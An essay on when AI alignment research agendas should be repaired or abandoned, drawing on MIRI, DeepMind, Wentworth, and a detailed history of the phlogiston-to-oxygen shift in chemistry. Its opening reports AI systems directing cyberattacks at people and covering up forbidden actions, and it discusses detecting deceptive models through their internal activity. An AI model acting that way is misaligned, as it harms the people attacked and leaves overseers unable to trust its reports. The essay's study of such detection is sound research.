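# When to abandon a stalled AI alignment research agenda and when to repair it

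## What it means to abandon or repair a research agenda

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people checking them. It is a central part of AI safety, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from building and using AI. Some of those harms have already occurred on a small scale. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Much alignment research starts from the worry that a far more capable system could do the same and nobody could stop it.

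No one yet knows a reliable way to rule that out, so researchers commit for long periods to ideas that may be wrong. A research agenda is a programme of work built around one such idea. Suppose some researchers think a language model cannot deceive anyone without leaving a trace in its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. We will call their agenda the tell agenda, after the twitch that gives away a bluffing poker player.

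The bet about the trace is the agenda's core claim, and a group that gives it up is working on something else. The agenda also has auxiliary assumptions that the group can change without abandoning it, such as that the trace looks much the same in different models, or that a lie told on instruction leaves the same trace as an unprompted one. (The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called these two layers the "hard core" and the "protective belt".) The group's method is to collect thousands of true and false statements from models and train a small detector to separate them by internal activity alone. It measures progress by the share of lies the detector catches on unfamiliar topics, at a fixed rate of false alarms. The group's account of how success would reduce risk is that an AI company would run the detector continuously on its models and shut down any model that is lying about what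 it is doing.

Alignment research often improves on its measures of progress without advancing the goal they are meant to track. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most branches of AI, but when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the remaining 0.1% could include that catastrophe. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, goes further in *The Plan* (2021). He grants that anyone can devise proxy measures of alignment, but doubts that improving on them brings aligned AI closer, just as no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders would get anyone to the moon.

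### What counts as a stall

An agenda has stalled when people keep working on it but, for longer than they had reason to expect, the work has brought them no closer to the outcome in the agenda's success story. For example, the tell group's detector might catch 60% of lies in the first year and 80% in the second, then hover around 82% for three more because every trick that helps on one model hurts on another. The agenda has stalled even if the group publishes steadily throughout, because a stall is measured by progress toward the goal, not by the number of papers.

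A slow agenda differs from a stalled one because it is still getting closer to its goal, but slowness can also be a good reason to quit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began a project in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the repeated numerical adjustment that produces today's models. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This was partly because progress was slow. Soares thought alignment had to be solved before AI with general human-level abilities arrived, and that a project too slow to meet that deadline was worth giving up for one with a real chance of meeting it.

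No one had refuted the project either. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. A refutation would have settled that by showing that the core claim was false. Alignment agendas are seldom refuted, so a stalled agenda has usually neither succeeded nor been shown to be wrong. To refute the tell agenda, for example, someone would have to show that a model can lie with no usable difference in its internal activity. A failed detector does not show this, because a better one might succeed.

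Neither funding nor fashion is a good sign of whether an agenda has stalled. MIRI gave up on its leading project in a year when it was well funded. It had received $4.38 million from the funder Open Philanthropy alone, expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million, and skipped its usual winter fundraiser because its plans were unsettled. Wentworth's later essay *The Field of AI Alignment* describes the opposite case, in which funding outlasts progress. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Wentworth holds that Bob has achieved nothing that matters, though he declines to argue for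 this in the essay and many people working on debate would disagree. Even if Wentworth is wrong about debate, funders can easily see results but can hardly see progress towards safety, so an agenda that yields small results can go on long after it has stalled.

### Repair, pause, abandonment and salvage

Repairing an agenda means changing its auxiliary assumptions or methods in response to a failure while keeping the core claim. If the tell group discovers that lies told on instruction look nothing like unprompted ones, it can drop the assumption that the two are alike, collect unprompted lies and retrain. Abandoning an agenda means ceasing to work on its core claim, whether or not anyone has shown that claim to be false. Pausing means stopping with a condition for resuming, such as the development of a more precise tool for reading internal activity. Without such a condition, a pause is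 hard to tell from abandonment. Salvage is what people take from the agenda for later use. Another team might use the collected lies to test whether models write honestly about their own reasoning.

Some people can abandon a research agenda while others try to repair it. In 2020, some of MIRI's staff tried to rescue the 2017 project, some moved to other experiments and some left the organisation. The leadership considered carrying the project's insights into later plans in another form. Many of them, Soares included, still had some hope in the theory, but a rescue would use up time they could spend looking for a better plan.

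A team that keeps its name but changes its goal is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has a team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had turned to whichever safety problems its skills suited best. It said that the new work was no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that it did not much care what anyone called the team. It also wrote that it could not rule out the old goal succeeding with more time and investment, and that it was not asking others to stop pursuing it. By the definitions above, the team abandoned an agenda and salvaged its tools and skills, but did not reject its core claim.

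Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar turn a year later, though its case is harder to classify. Lindsey describes a move away from a long-term programme to fully understand neural networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But the team is also starting new basic research on how models think, at other levels of detail. Such a shift in emphasis can be abandonment for some team members and repair for others.

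A team that keeps its goal but changes every method has repaired its agenda if the new work still relies on the core claim, and has abandoned it otherwise. The core claim is easy to confuse with the goal. The tell group's goal is to catch deceptive models, and its core claim is that deception leaves an internal trace. If the group replaces its detectors with interrogation, asking a model the same question forty ways and looking for contradictions, it has kept the goal but abandoned the agenda, because nothing in the new work relies on an internal trace. If it instead starts altering the model's internal activity directly, to see which changes turn a lie into the truth, it has repaired the agenda, because the new methods still depend on that trace.

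Wentworth's own research is a real example of the second kind. He is betting that progress depends on understanding "natural abstraction", roughly why certain simplified descriptions of the world would suit any mind that had to deal with it. In *The Plan* (2025) he reports that the plan has hardly changed in several years. He worked mainly on one mathematical tool for it in 2023 and 2024, then began looking for the next tool in 2025 without knowing what it would look like. One reader replied that progress was slow by Wentworth's own forecasts, and that the theory was too simple because it generalised from a handful of examples. If the reader is right, the agenda may have stalled, though Wentworth has not abandoned it.

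MIRI defines itself differently. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that if a belief or strategy typical of the organisation turned out to be wrong, MIRI should "just ditch" it and move on, so the organisation can continue however many agendas it abandons.

All of this assumes that someone has stated the core claim precisely enough to tell when it has been abandoned. A vague claim, such as "understanding models better will help", is compatible with almost any work, so no one could show that its holders had abandoned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, preferred a looser unit, the "research tradition", to Lakatos's inflexible core. If a tradition changes a little each year, there may be no clear point at which repair becomes abandonment.

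### Working on what one does not believe

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it by making it more precise, applying it to new cases, and drawing out and testing its consequences. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, stress that researchers can pursue a theory without believing it, or even thinking it more probable than its rivals. Physicists, for example, learn from simplified models of magnets that they know to be false.

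A researcher can have good reason to work on an agenda whose core claim she thinks is probably false. As a rough example, suppose she gives the tell agenda's core claim a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, she thinks five years' work has a 50% chance of producing a good detector, which she values at 100 units of reduced risk. Her expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units. The same effort spent improving existing safety tests has a 90% chance of working and would be worth 2 units if it did, for an expected gain of 1.8 units. She should therefore work on the tell agenda.

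After three years without results, she still thinks the claim has about a 10% chance of being true, but her estimate of the chance of getting a detector out of it in the time left has fallen from 50% to 10%. The expected gain is down to 1 unit, so she should leave the agenda even though nobody has refuted the claim. Soares's position in 2020 was similar. Real estimates are never this tidy, and Duerr and Fischer say that such weighing seldom reduces to a calculation.

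Laudan held that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. A scientist can then accept the mainstream view while working on a marginal one, as NYU lecture notes on Laudan observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no agreed way to count problems. The motion of the planets, for example, could count as one problem or eight. The pursuit rule also has a weakness when applied to stalled agendas, which by definition are solving little. Someone who followed it strictly would leave a stalled agenda at once for any faster one, even when a single repair would have restarted its progress.

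### Who decides

In the example, one researcher weighed the costs and benefits. Duerr and Fischer want any account of pursuit to specify, among other things, whose costs and benefits are at stake. In alignment, at least four parties have a say: the researcher, the laboratory that employs her, the funder and the field as a whole.

A researcher has one career and a particular set of skills. If twenty people already work on the tell agenda, she would add little by joining them and may do better elsewhere, even if the agenda is sound. Lindsey argues that Anthropic needs tools for looking inside its models now, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. This argument is strong for Anthropic, which has models to release, but weak for a university mathematician with no model to monitor. A funder can support ten long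 shots and be content if one succeeds, which no researcher can do in one career. But funders also depend most on visible results, so they are the most likely to keep Bob and lose Alice.

Whether a field abandons an agenda depends on many individual decisions, and the overall result can be bad even when each decision is reasonable. If an agenda has a 5% chance of working, each of its twenty researchers may be right to leave, yet the field would be worse off if all twenty left. This problem partly underlies an argument in the comments on the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A critic complained that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said beforehand what his theory would be good for. The critic also complained that much of the field seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence.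 Others replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps, which can reduce the risk a great deal. The DeepMind team could be right about its own next project even if the critic is right about what would happen if every team reasoned the same way.

### Why chemistry became the comparison

People in alignment describe the state of their field in terms borrowed from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is a scientific community's shared framework: its basic theory, model solutions, and sense of which questions are worth asking. Scientists ordinarily use the paradigm to solve puzzles and do not seriously test it. When the paradigm fails to explain a growing number of results, the community enters a crisis and may adopt a different one. A pre-paradigmatic field has not yet acquired its first paradigm.

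In *The Plan*, Wentworth called alignment "basically-preparadigmatic". He thought researchers did not know which questions mattered most, which approximations worked, what they could safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts, all of which engineers know when they put a satellite into orbit. He expected a workable paradigm in about five years. Three years later, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, he called the hope that the field would get there "basically dead". He thought some shared framework had formed, but around the problems that were easy to work on, with researchers acting like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Many of those researchers would say they had good reasons for starting with the easier problems.

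Starting from Wentworth's description of a pre-paradigmatic field, a short forum essay suggested that alignment resembles alchemy more than archaeology, a comparison someone else had proposed. It argued that archaeologists agree on how to study their subject, whereas alchemists shared grand aims, such as turning base metals into gold and finding the secret of eternal youth, but were deeply confused about how to reach them. The essay proposed that alignment should look for its own phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, as a step towards its own oxygen. It was presented as a quick and dirty reaction, and it warned against reducing scientific revolutions to a string of discoveries.

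The essay combines two episodes that are better kept separate. When alchemy gave way to chemistry, a confused field gained a common framework. When oxygen replaced phlogiston, chemists already had a theory that worked tolerably well, and they had to choose between patching it and dropping it before anyone could know the outcome. A researcher on a stalled agenda faces the same choice as the phlogiston chemists, though they, unlike Soares, had no deadline.

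## How chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen

In the mid-eighteenth century, most chemists believed that wood, charcoal, sulphur and metals all contained phlogiston, which escaped when they burned. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl had named it around 1700, developing Johann Joachim Becher's idea that bodies contain an inflammable kind of earth. By the 1790s, most chemists had accepted the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier's view that burning things take in oxygen from the air. In the intervening decades, phlogiston's defenders repeatedly repaired their theory. Some of the repairs were reasonable, and one led to a striking experiment.

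### Burning, rusting, smelting and breathing

Most metals slowly turn into a dull powder when heated in air. Chemists called the powder a calx and the change calcination. Modern chemists call the powder an oxide, and rust is a familiar example. Stahl thought calcination was a slow kind of burning. In his view, a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston, and it became a calx when the phlogiston left.

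If a metal becomes calx by losing phlogiston, putting phlogiston back should restore the metal. On this theory, smelters had been doing this for centuries when they heated ore, which is largely calx, with charcoal. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so Stahl's followers took it to be nearly all phlogiston. They thought this phlogiston passed into the ore and turned it into metal.

Stahl also had laboratory evidence. When he melted tin, an ash formed on the surface, and stirring in a little fat or resin turned the ash back into tin. In his best-known experiment, he combined sulphuric acid with powdered charcoal and obtained sulphur. Because sulphur burns and the acid does not, he concluded that inflammable matter had moved from the charcoal into the acid. The English chemist Joseph Priestley, in *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783),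 wrote that Stahl's great discovery was that the same principle could pass between sulphur, wood and all the metals, however different they were in other ways.

According to Stahl, a candle in a closed jar soon goes out because air can hold only so much phlogiston. Priestley thought that lungs also release phlogiston into the air, so an animal in a closed jar suffocates for the same reason.

Chemists sometimes meant different things by "phlogiston". Stahl thought it was an earth, while others identified it with fire, light or a particular gas.

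### Lavoisier's reversal

Lavoisier explained the same processes as the gain of oxygen rather than the loss of phlogiston. He treated metals, sulphur and phosphorus as simple substances, and a calx as a compound of a metal and oxygen.

| Process | Phlogiston theory | Lavoisier's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | The fuel gives phlogiston to the air | The fuel takes oxygen from the air |
| Calcination | The metal loses phlogiston, leaving calx | The metal combines with oxygen, making calx |
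| Smelting | Charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx | Charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |
| Breathing | The lungs give phlogiston to the air | The lungs take oxygen from the air |
| A candle dying in a jar | The air is full of phlogiston | The oxygen has run out |

Lavoisier proposed that a fire gives off heat because oxygen gas contains caloric, a weightless fluid of heat, which is released when the oxygen combines with the fuel.

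The two theories mirrored each other so closely that chemists could describe most observations equally well with either. Weight was the obvious place to look for a difference.

### Why a calx weighs more than its metal

A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, but it should weigh less if the metal only loses something in becoming a calx. Chemists had known of this weight gain in some metals since before Stahl, and in 1772 the Dijon chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that it was true of metals in general. By 1774, Lavoisier had heated metals in closed vessels and found that the weight they gained was about the weight of the air they absorbed.

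A few of phlogiston's defenders responded by changing the assumption that all matter is heavy. In the 1760s the French chemist Jean-Pierre Chardenon proposed that phlogiston was naturally light, so a metal grew heavier by losing it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would oppose him. Guyton tried a milder version, in which phlogiston had weight but less than the same volume of air, so it buoyed a metal up. But air buoys a body up in proportion to its volume, and a calx has a larger volume than the metal it came from, so buoyancy would reduce the calx's measured weight more than the metal's. Neither version led anyone to a new finding.

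Priestley wrote that the idea of phlogiston as a "principle of levity", with negative weight, had had great patrons. According to the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, only a few people entertained this idea, and phlogiston's defenders did not generally resort to it. The German chemist Friedrich Gren was still defending negative weight in the late 1780s, but gave it up in 1790 after a physicist objected.

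The more common repair was to accept Lavoisier's result and argue that a metal becoming a calx loses phlogiston but also takes in something heavier. Chemists disagreed about what this was. Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist, thought the calx ended up containing "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), while the English chemist Henry Cavendish thought it ended up containing water. Priestley held each view at different times.

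This repair gave up the assumption that a metal only loses something during calcination. It accounted for the weights, but only by borrowing a finding that Lavoisier already had, and it weakened the original case for phlogiston. Stahl had inferred that phlogiston existed because something evidently passed between substances when metals formed and decayed. Now both sides agreed that something other than phlogiston also passed between these substances.

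### Mercury calx and the discovery of oxygen

Mercury turns into a red calx at moderate heat and back into liquid metal at higher heat, with no charcoal present. The change back to metal should be impossible by Stahl's account, because the calx has no source of phlogiston.

Experiments that Priestley published in 1775 made the difficulty more serious. He sealed the red calx in a glass vessel with nothing but mercury and heated it with a burning lens. The calx turned into mercury and gave off a gas that was new to him. He concluded that this gas, now called oxygen, could take up more phlogiston than ordinary air because it started with less, and he named it dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier gave a simpler explanation, that the calx was mercury combined with the gas and heat had separated them.

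Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a chemist working in Sweden, tried to repair the theory by changing its assumption about heat. He proposed that heat was a compound of phlogiston and oxygen, fine enough to pass through glass. In his account, the calx took phlogiston from the heat and released the oxygen. This had a new consequence, that anything burned in a sealed vessel should lose weight as the heat leaked out, but chemists who checked found no loss.

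Priestley later changed a different assumption. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water* (1796), he argued that this one calx was an exception because the mercury had absorbed air while keeping all or nearly all of its phlogiston. He pointed out that another mercury calx could not be fully turned back by heat alone and needed charcoal or hydrogen, as the theory required. That was a fair point, but his argument committed him to saying that two samples of mercury could contain different amounts of phlogiston and still behave identically in every chemical process, so no experiment on the metal could show how much phlogiston it held.

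Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Air and Water*, a chapter of their biography of Cavendish, conclude that the phlogiston theory did not anticipate the new gases, including oxygen, though it could accommodate them. Priestley's own account suggests they are right. He wrote that his observations led him to the composition of air "in a way of which I had then no idea". Chang (2012), in *Water*, instead credits the theory with the discovery of oxygen, because Priestley made the gas while working within it.

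### Priestley's lead experiment

The boldest repair was to identify phlogiston with hydrogen, which chemists then called inflammable air. Cavendish had collected the gas in 1766 by dissolving metals in dilute acid, and thought it was phlogiston escaping from the metals. Kirwan argued at length in 1782 that the two were the same. Chemists who accepted this no longer had to assume that phlogiston couldn't be isolated, which made the theory much easier to test. If hydrogen was phlogiston, a calx heated in hydrogen should absorb it and become metal.

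Priestley admitted that Lavoisier's arguments had strongly inclined him to change sides. In 1782 he told a fellow member of the Lunar Society, a scientific club in Birmingham, that the society had almost given up phlogiston before his latest experiments.

He first drove all the air out of some lead calx, then put it on a piece of broken crucible inside a large glass vessel full of hydrogen. The open end of the vessel stood in water, so the water would rise if the gas disappeared. Then he focused sunlight on the calx with a lens. The calx dried, turned black and became liquid lead, and the water rose.

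In the first trial, about 45 ounce measures of gas shrank to five. He repeated it with a more carefully prepared calx, and 101 ounce measures shrank to two. The remaining gas still burned much like fresh hydrogen, so he did not think the calx had absorbed one component of the gas and left another. Ammonia produced metal about as well as hydrogen did, but fixed air, nitrogen, oxygen and common air produced none. Tin, bismuth and silver also formed in hydrogen, but zinc and arsenic did not.

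Priestley concluded that the lead had completely absorbed the hydrogen, and therefore that hydrogen was pure phlogiston. This was a striking result, and the one he and Kirwan needed.

Priestley, however, had been unable to weigh the solid before and after heating it. He often tried, but the heat vaporised some of the calx onto the glass. He wrote that he did not doubt the absorbed gas would have added to the solid's weight. The two theories plainly differed only on this measurement. In modern figures, 223 grams of lead calx give up 16 grams of oxygen, which join 2 grams of hydrogen to make 18 grams of water, leaving 207 grams of lead. The solid should have gained 2 grams if Priestley was right, or lost 16 if Lavoisier was.

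Lavoisier offered the other interpretation within months. Cavendish had found in 1781 that exploding hydrogen with oxygen produces water, and Cavendish's assistant, Charles Blagden, told Lavoisier about it in Paris in June 1783. Lavoisier reasoned that Priestley's calx must have lost weight, as other calces do when they become metal, and that the missing oxygen had combined with the hydrogen to form water. Priestley had not noticed any water in the vessel, but the vessel was standing in water, which could have hidden it.

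Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found that it produced water. Something had come out of the calx, so he could no longer say that the hydrogen had simply gone into it.

### What water is made of

The new water did not force Priestley to accept oxygen, because Cavendish had found another way to explain it. In 1784 Cavendish published a theory in which hydrogen was water with extra phlogiston, and oxygen was water with its phlogiston removed. When the two gases combined, the excess cancelled the deficit:

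- Lavoisier: hydrogen + oxygen → water
- Cavendish: (water + phlogiston) + (water − phlogiston) → water

Cavendish no longer thought that hydrogen was pure phlogiston, but he still believed that phlogiston existed and held the ancient belief that water is an element. Priestley could now say that the lead calx absorbed phlogiston and released water.

The same move worked on Lavoisier's most famous demonstration, in which steam passed over red-hot iron comes out as hydrogen and the iron gains weight. To Lavoisier, the iron had taken oxygen from the water. To Priestley, it had absorbed water and released phlogiston. In 1796 he challenged his opponents to get the oxygen back out of the iron, which they had not done, and noted that the black substance in question did not go on to rust, as partly oxidised iron ought to. (The modern answer is that the iron holds its oxygen too firmly for ordinary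 heating to drive it out.)

This repair was ingenious, but it led to no successful prediction that Lavoisier's theory did not also give. Its one distinct consequence was that if hydrogen contains water, drying it thoroughly enough should change it. Kirwan, who still supported phlogiston, objected that hydrogen could be dried without limit and keep all its properties.

Priestley's later repairs were harder to test. When he exploded hydrogen and oxygen in closed vessels, he often got nitric acid as well as water, and he took this as proof that the two gases do not simply make water. Cavendish had already traced the acid to nitrogen contaminating the gases. When the oxygen was in excess and very pure, adding a little nitrogen made the liquid more acidic, and when the hydrogen was in excess, no acid formed. Priestley insisted that his gases were pure and proposed that oxygen contained a "principle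 of acidity", which combined with phlogiston to form the acid. When an experiment yielded only water, he suggested that the acid was so volatile that it had escaped, so he could treat acid as support for his theory without treating its absence as evidence against it.

Still, Priestley changed his mind more readily than this suggests. In *Experiments and Observations Relating to the Principle of Acidity* (1788), he recalled that he had at first accepted without objection that water consists of two gases, since his own experiments seemed to support it.

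### Lavoisier's own errors

Lavoisier's theory also failed in places, and his contemporaries knew it. Caloric was no easier to isolate than phlogiston, yet he put it in the first chapter of his 1789 textbook and at the top of his table of simple substances, next to light. The theory also predicted some results wrongly. If the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas giving up its caloric as it turns solid or liquid, a fuel that burns to a gas should produce little heat, but charcoal burns to a gas and produces a great deal.

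Gunpowder was a harder case for Lavoisier's theory because it burns without air. Its oxygen is already in a solid, which by his account should have little caloric to release. The chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of Lavoisier's closest allies, pressed this objection. According to Chang, Lavoisier offered only ad hoc explanations that led to no new predictions.

Lavoisier wrote that nobody was obliged to think of caloric as a real substance, since it was enough to call it the cause of heat, whatever that was. Chang regards this as routine caution that Lavoisier did not act on. Whether or not Lavoisier meant it, his claims about which substances combine, and in what weights, did not depend on caloric, but his explanation of why fire is hot did. Chemists had originally introduced phlogiston to explain heat and light.

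Lavoisier's other large error was about acids. The name "oxygen" comes from Greek words for "acid-generator", because he believed every acid contains it. He had good grounds, since he and others had found oxygen in the acids of sulphur, phosphorus, carbon and nitrogen. Also, where an element formed two acids, the one with more oxygen was the stronger.

He therefore expected to find oxygen in muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid. Nobody could extract any, but he was confident enough to list the "muriatic radical", the part that would remain without the oxygen, among his simple substances. Hydrochloric acid consists of hydrogen and chlorine. Lavoisier's followers mistook chlorine for a compound of muriatic acid and oxygen, and Humphry Davy established that it was an element only in 1810. In 1790, the German chemist Johann Friedrich Westrumb had already shown that many substances burn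 in chlorine, which contradicted Lavoisier's earlier claim that things burn only in oxygen.

Berthollet had meanwhile concluded that prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide) contains no oxygen either. He proposed that chemists define an acid by its ability to combine with bases to form salts, and not worry too much about the etymology of "oxygen". This repair changed an auxiliary assumption and left the core claim about burning alone.

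Because of his theory of acids, Lavoisier also expected hydrogen burned in oxygen to produce an acid. He looked for one in 1777 and again in 1781 and 1782, found none, and missed the water. His claim that water is a compound was therefore also a repair, made after Cavendish's result to account for something his theory had led him not to expect. That claim did more than any other to win chemists over.

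### Whether the evidence justified the switch

In *Why did oxygen supplant phlogiston?* (1976), Alan Musgrave concluded that chemists were right to change sides. He used Lakatos's test, which judges a programme by whether its changes lead to successful new predictions. He had taken up the case hoping to refute Lakatos, but reported that the history fits the test "like a glove". He argued that phlogiston passed the test up to Priestley's lead experiment, but that from 1783 its defenders could only adjust their theory to other people's discoveries, while Lavoisier's programme kept producing new predictions.

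Chang considers Musgrave's account the best philosophical one available, but thinks it fails by its own standard. Musgrave's main example of a new prediction by Lavoisier is that water would form in Priestley's vessel, but Cavendish's phlogiston theory implied this too. Another example is that iron filings would rust under water and give off hydrogen, which also follows if the iron passes its phlogiston to the water. Lavoisier's confident prediction about muriatic acid was false. In his 2012 lecture, Chang concluded that chemists had no conclusive reason from evidence, simplicity or progress to eliminate phlogiston, and that they did so "prematurely".

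Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, the second of two papers. In the first, they examined the main late phlogiston theories and found that each had either reached an impasse or included features that other defenders of phlogiston would not accept. In the second, they compared those theories with Lavoisier's on calcination, water, acids, heat and much else, as a well-informed chemist could have done in 1790 or 1791. They found that the comparison overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier by then, though it had been less clear earlier, and they put the turning point at 1785.

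Much of this disagreement comes from what each side compares. Chang is convincing about single reactions. Given the lead experiment alone, a chemist in 1784 had little reason to prefer Lavoisier's reading to Cavendish's. But Cavendish needed his theory to work for other reactions too. He accepted that a metal absorbs oxygen when it becomes a calx, and said that adding oxygen amounts to removing phlogiston and adding water. Removing phlogiston would therefore amount to adding oxygen and removing water. But when he made nitric acid by passing sparks through nitrogen and oxygen, he said that the nitrogen had lost its phlogiston, and in that case the loss amounted to adding both oxygen and water. Cavendish noticed that he had two explanations, and treated the difference as a matter of how dilute the acid was. This looks like a contradiction, though Chang says he can find none in Cavendish's theory.

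Chang also argues that disagreement among phlogiston's defenders doesn't show that any of them was irrational, and that Lavoisier's followers disagreed too, about light and caloric. That is true, but then we have to judge each version of phlogiston on its own record. Martin Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, likewise objects that ideas about phlogiston never formed a single system that chemists could have preserved. Even the core claim had changed, since Stahl's phlogiston left a metal when it became a calx, whereas Cavendish's stayed behind, bound up in water.

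The case for accepting oxygen was therefore strong by 1791 but had been much weaker in 1783. Chang's word "prematurely" is mostly about a separate question, whether anyone should have kept pursuing phlogiston. Anyone who continued would have needed an idea of what to try next.

Two chemists who abandoned phlogiston explained why. Berthollet wrote in May 1785 that he had defended it as long as Lavoisier could not explain where hydrogen came from and was wrong about nitric acid. By then he thought Lavoisier had solved both problems. Kirwan held out until 1791. His theory required hydrogen and oxygen to combine into fixed air inside a calx, but that year he admitted that he had no clear experiment in which they did. Without one he could not show that metals contained hydrogen, and he wrote that he was laying down his arms.

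## Whether good explanations were lost with phlogiston

When Kirwan abandoned phlogiston in 1791, he gave up a theory that covered more than burning. Its defenders could explain, for instance, why metals resemble one another, which Lavoisier could not. Thomas Kuhn argued from such cases in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a new theory often fails to explain something its predecessor explained. Philosophers call this explanatory loss, or Kuhn loss. Kuhn wrote that Lavoisier's reform deprived chemistry of "some actual and much potential explanatory power", meaning some explanations chemists already had and many more they might have reached by developing the phlogiston theory further. *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory* (Vihalemm 2000) examines this passage closely.

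Chemists can lose data, problems and vocabulary as well as explanations. They lose data when they forget or ignore an observation. Priestley reported that distilled water treated with "nitrous vapour" grew warm, sparkled, and turned light blue and then green, and according to Chang, Lavoisier and his colleagues dismissed such oddities. Chemists lose a problem when they stop asking a question, whether or not anyone had answered it. They lose vocabulary when a word goes out of use, which may do no harm. The historians Boantza and Gal quote James St John, a supporter of Lavoisier's theory, who wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was still phlogiston in its main attributes, whether people called it phlogiston, caloric or fire.

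Some people take phlogiston's fate as a warning. One forum essay drew a moral for innovators in general, arguing that Lavoisier's followers threw out real insights and so delayed the understanding of energy and electrons by decades. Applied to alignment, the argument runs:

1. Chemists lost good explanations when they dropped phlogiston.
2. The loss held chemistry back.
3. Keeping the theory would have prevented the delay.
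4. Alignment research is enough like eighteenth-century chemistry for the same thing to happen there.

### What metals have in common

Metals shine, conduct electricity, and bend or stretch without breaking. Phlogiston's defenders thought it almost common sense that metals share these properties because they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier listed seventeen metals as separate simple substances, so in his theory they had no common ingredient to make them alike. Chang thinks Lavoisier's side rejected the question of why metals are alike more than it rejected phlogiston as the answer.

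Modern physicists explain the properties that metals share with electrons that can move through the whole solid. These electrons carry current, reflect light, and bind the atoms in a way that lets them slide past one another. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene therefore argued in 2008 that chemistry took more than a hundred years to regain the explanatory power that phlogiston had offered.

Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that there was no good explanation to regain. In the theory, phlogiston was also an ingredient of sulphur, phosphorus and everything else that burns. Sulphur is a brittle yellow solid that does not conduct electricity, so phlogiston could not explain what sets metals apart. If free electrons were the modern equivalent of phlogiston, sulphur should have them too.

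A defender of phlogiston could reply that Stahl thought sulphur was phlogiston combined with an acid, and a metal was phlogiston combined with a calx. Perhaps phlogiston makes only calces metallic. That answers Blumenthal's objection, but half of the explanation then depends on the calx, and nobody had explained what calces share that acids lack.

Readers of the forum essay complained instead that phlogiston only named what it was supposed to explain. One pointed out that a chemist could not use it to predict the colour of a metal's flame or which alloys would form, or to explain why charcoal extracts iron but not aluminium from its ore. The same reader thought "metals contain phlogiston" was no more informative than "metals are calces without their oxygen".

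Lavoisier had made a similar complaint in 1777, that phlogiston explained burning in a circle, since bodies were said to burn because they contain phlogiston and to contain phlogiston because they burn. Blumenthal remarks that one could say much the same of caloric. The complaint about burning is unfair, because Stahl had separate evidence that something passes between bodies. For example, fat turned tin ash back into tin.

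When chemists gave up phlogiston, they lost very little actual explanatory power about metals, though they lost some potential explanatory power. Stahl's experiments showed that one treatment makes many different calces metallic, but Lavoisier could explain this by saying that the treatment removes oxygen from all of them. Phlogiston added only the suggestion that metals are alike because they share an ingredient. The suggestion was right, and a later chemist would have known from it where to look, but nobody had worked it out in detail.

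Kuhn also thought that chemists lowered their standards after Lavoisier, so that failing to explain the qualities of compounds no longer counted against a theory. Blumenthal finds no historical evidence of this, and notes that the author Kuhn cited for it offered none.

Vihalemm denies that chemists lost any real scientific achievement. He distinguishes two meanings of phlogiston. One is an ancient "principle" that gave bodies their qualities. The other is a term in Stahl's working theory, in which adding phlogiston to a calx makes metal and removing it makes calx again. He counts only Stahl's working theory as science, and he is right that Lavoisier kept what it had achieved. But the explanation of why metals are alike came from the ancient principle, so his denial of any loss depends partly on not counting that explanation as science.

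### The heat in a fuel

Heat is a better example of a lost explanation. William Odling, a leading British chemist, argued in an 1871 lecture at the Royal Institution that phlogiston's defenders had correctly understood that all fuels have the same kind of power to give heat. They also saw that this power can pass to a body that lacks it, as when charcoal turns a calx that will not burn into a metal that will. Physicists by then called this power potential energy. Odling thought Lavoisier had shown that bodies take up oxygen when they burn, but had lost sight of the potential energy they give up.

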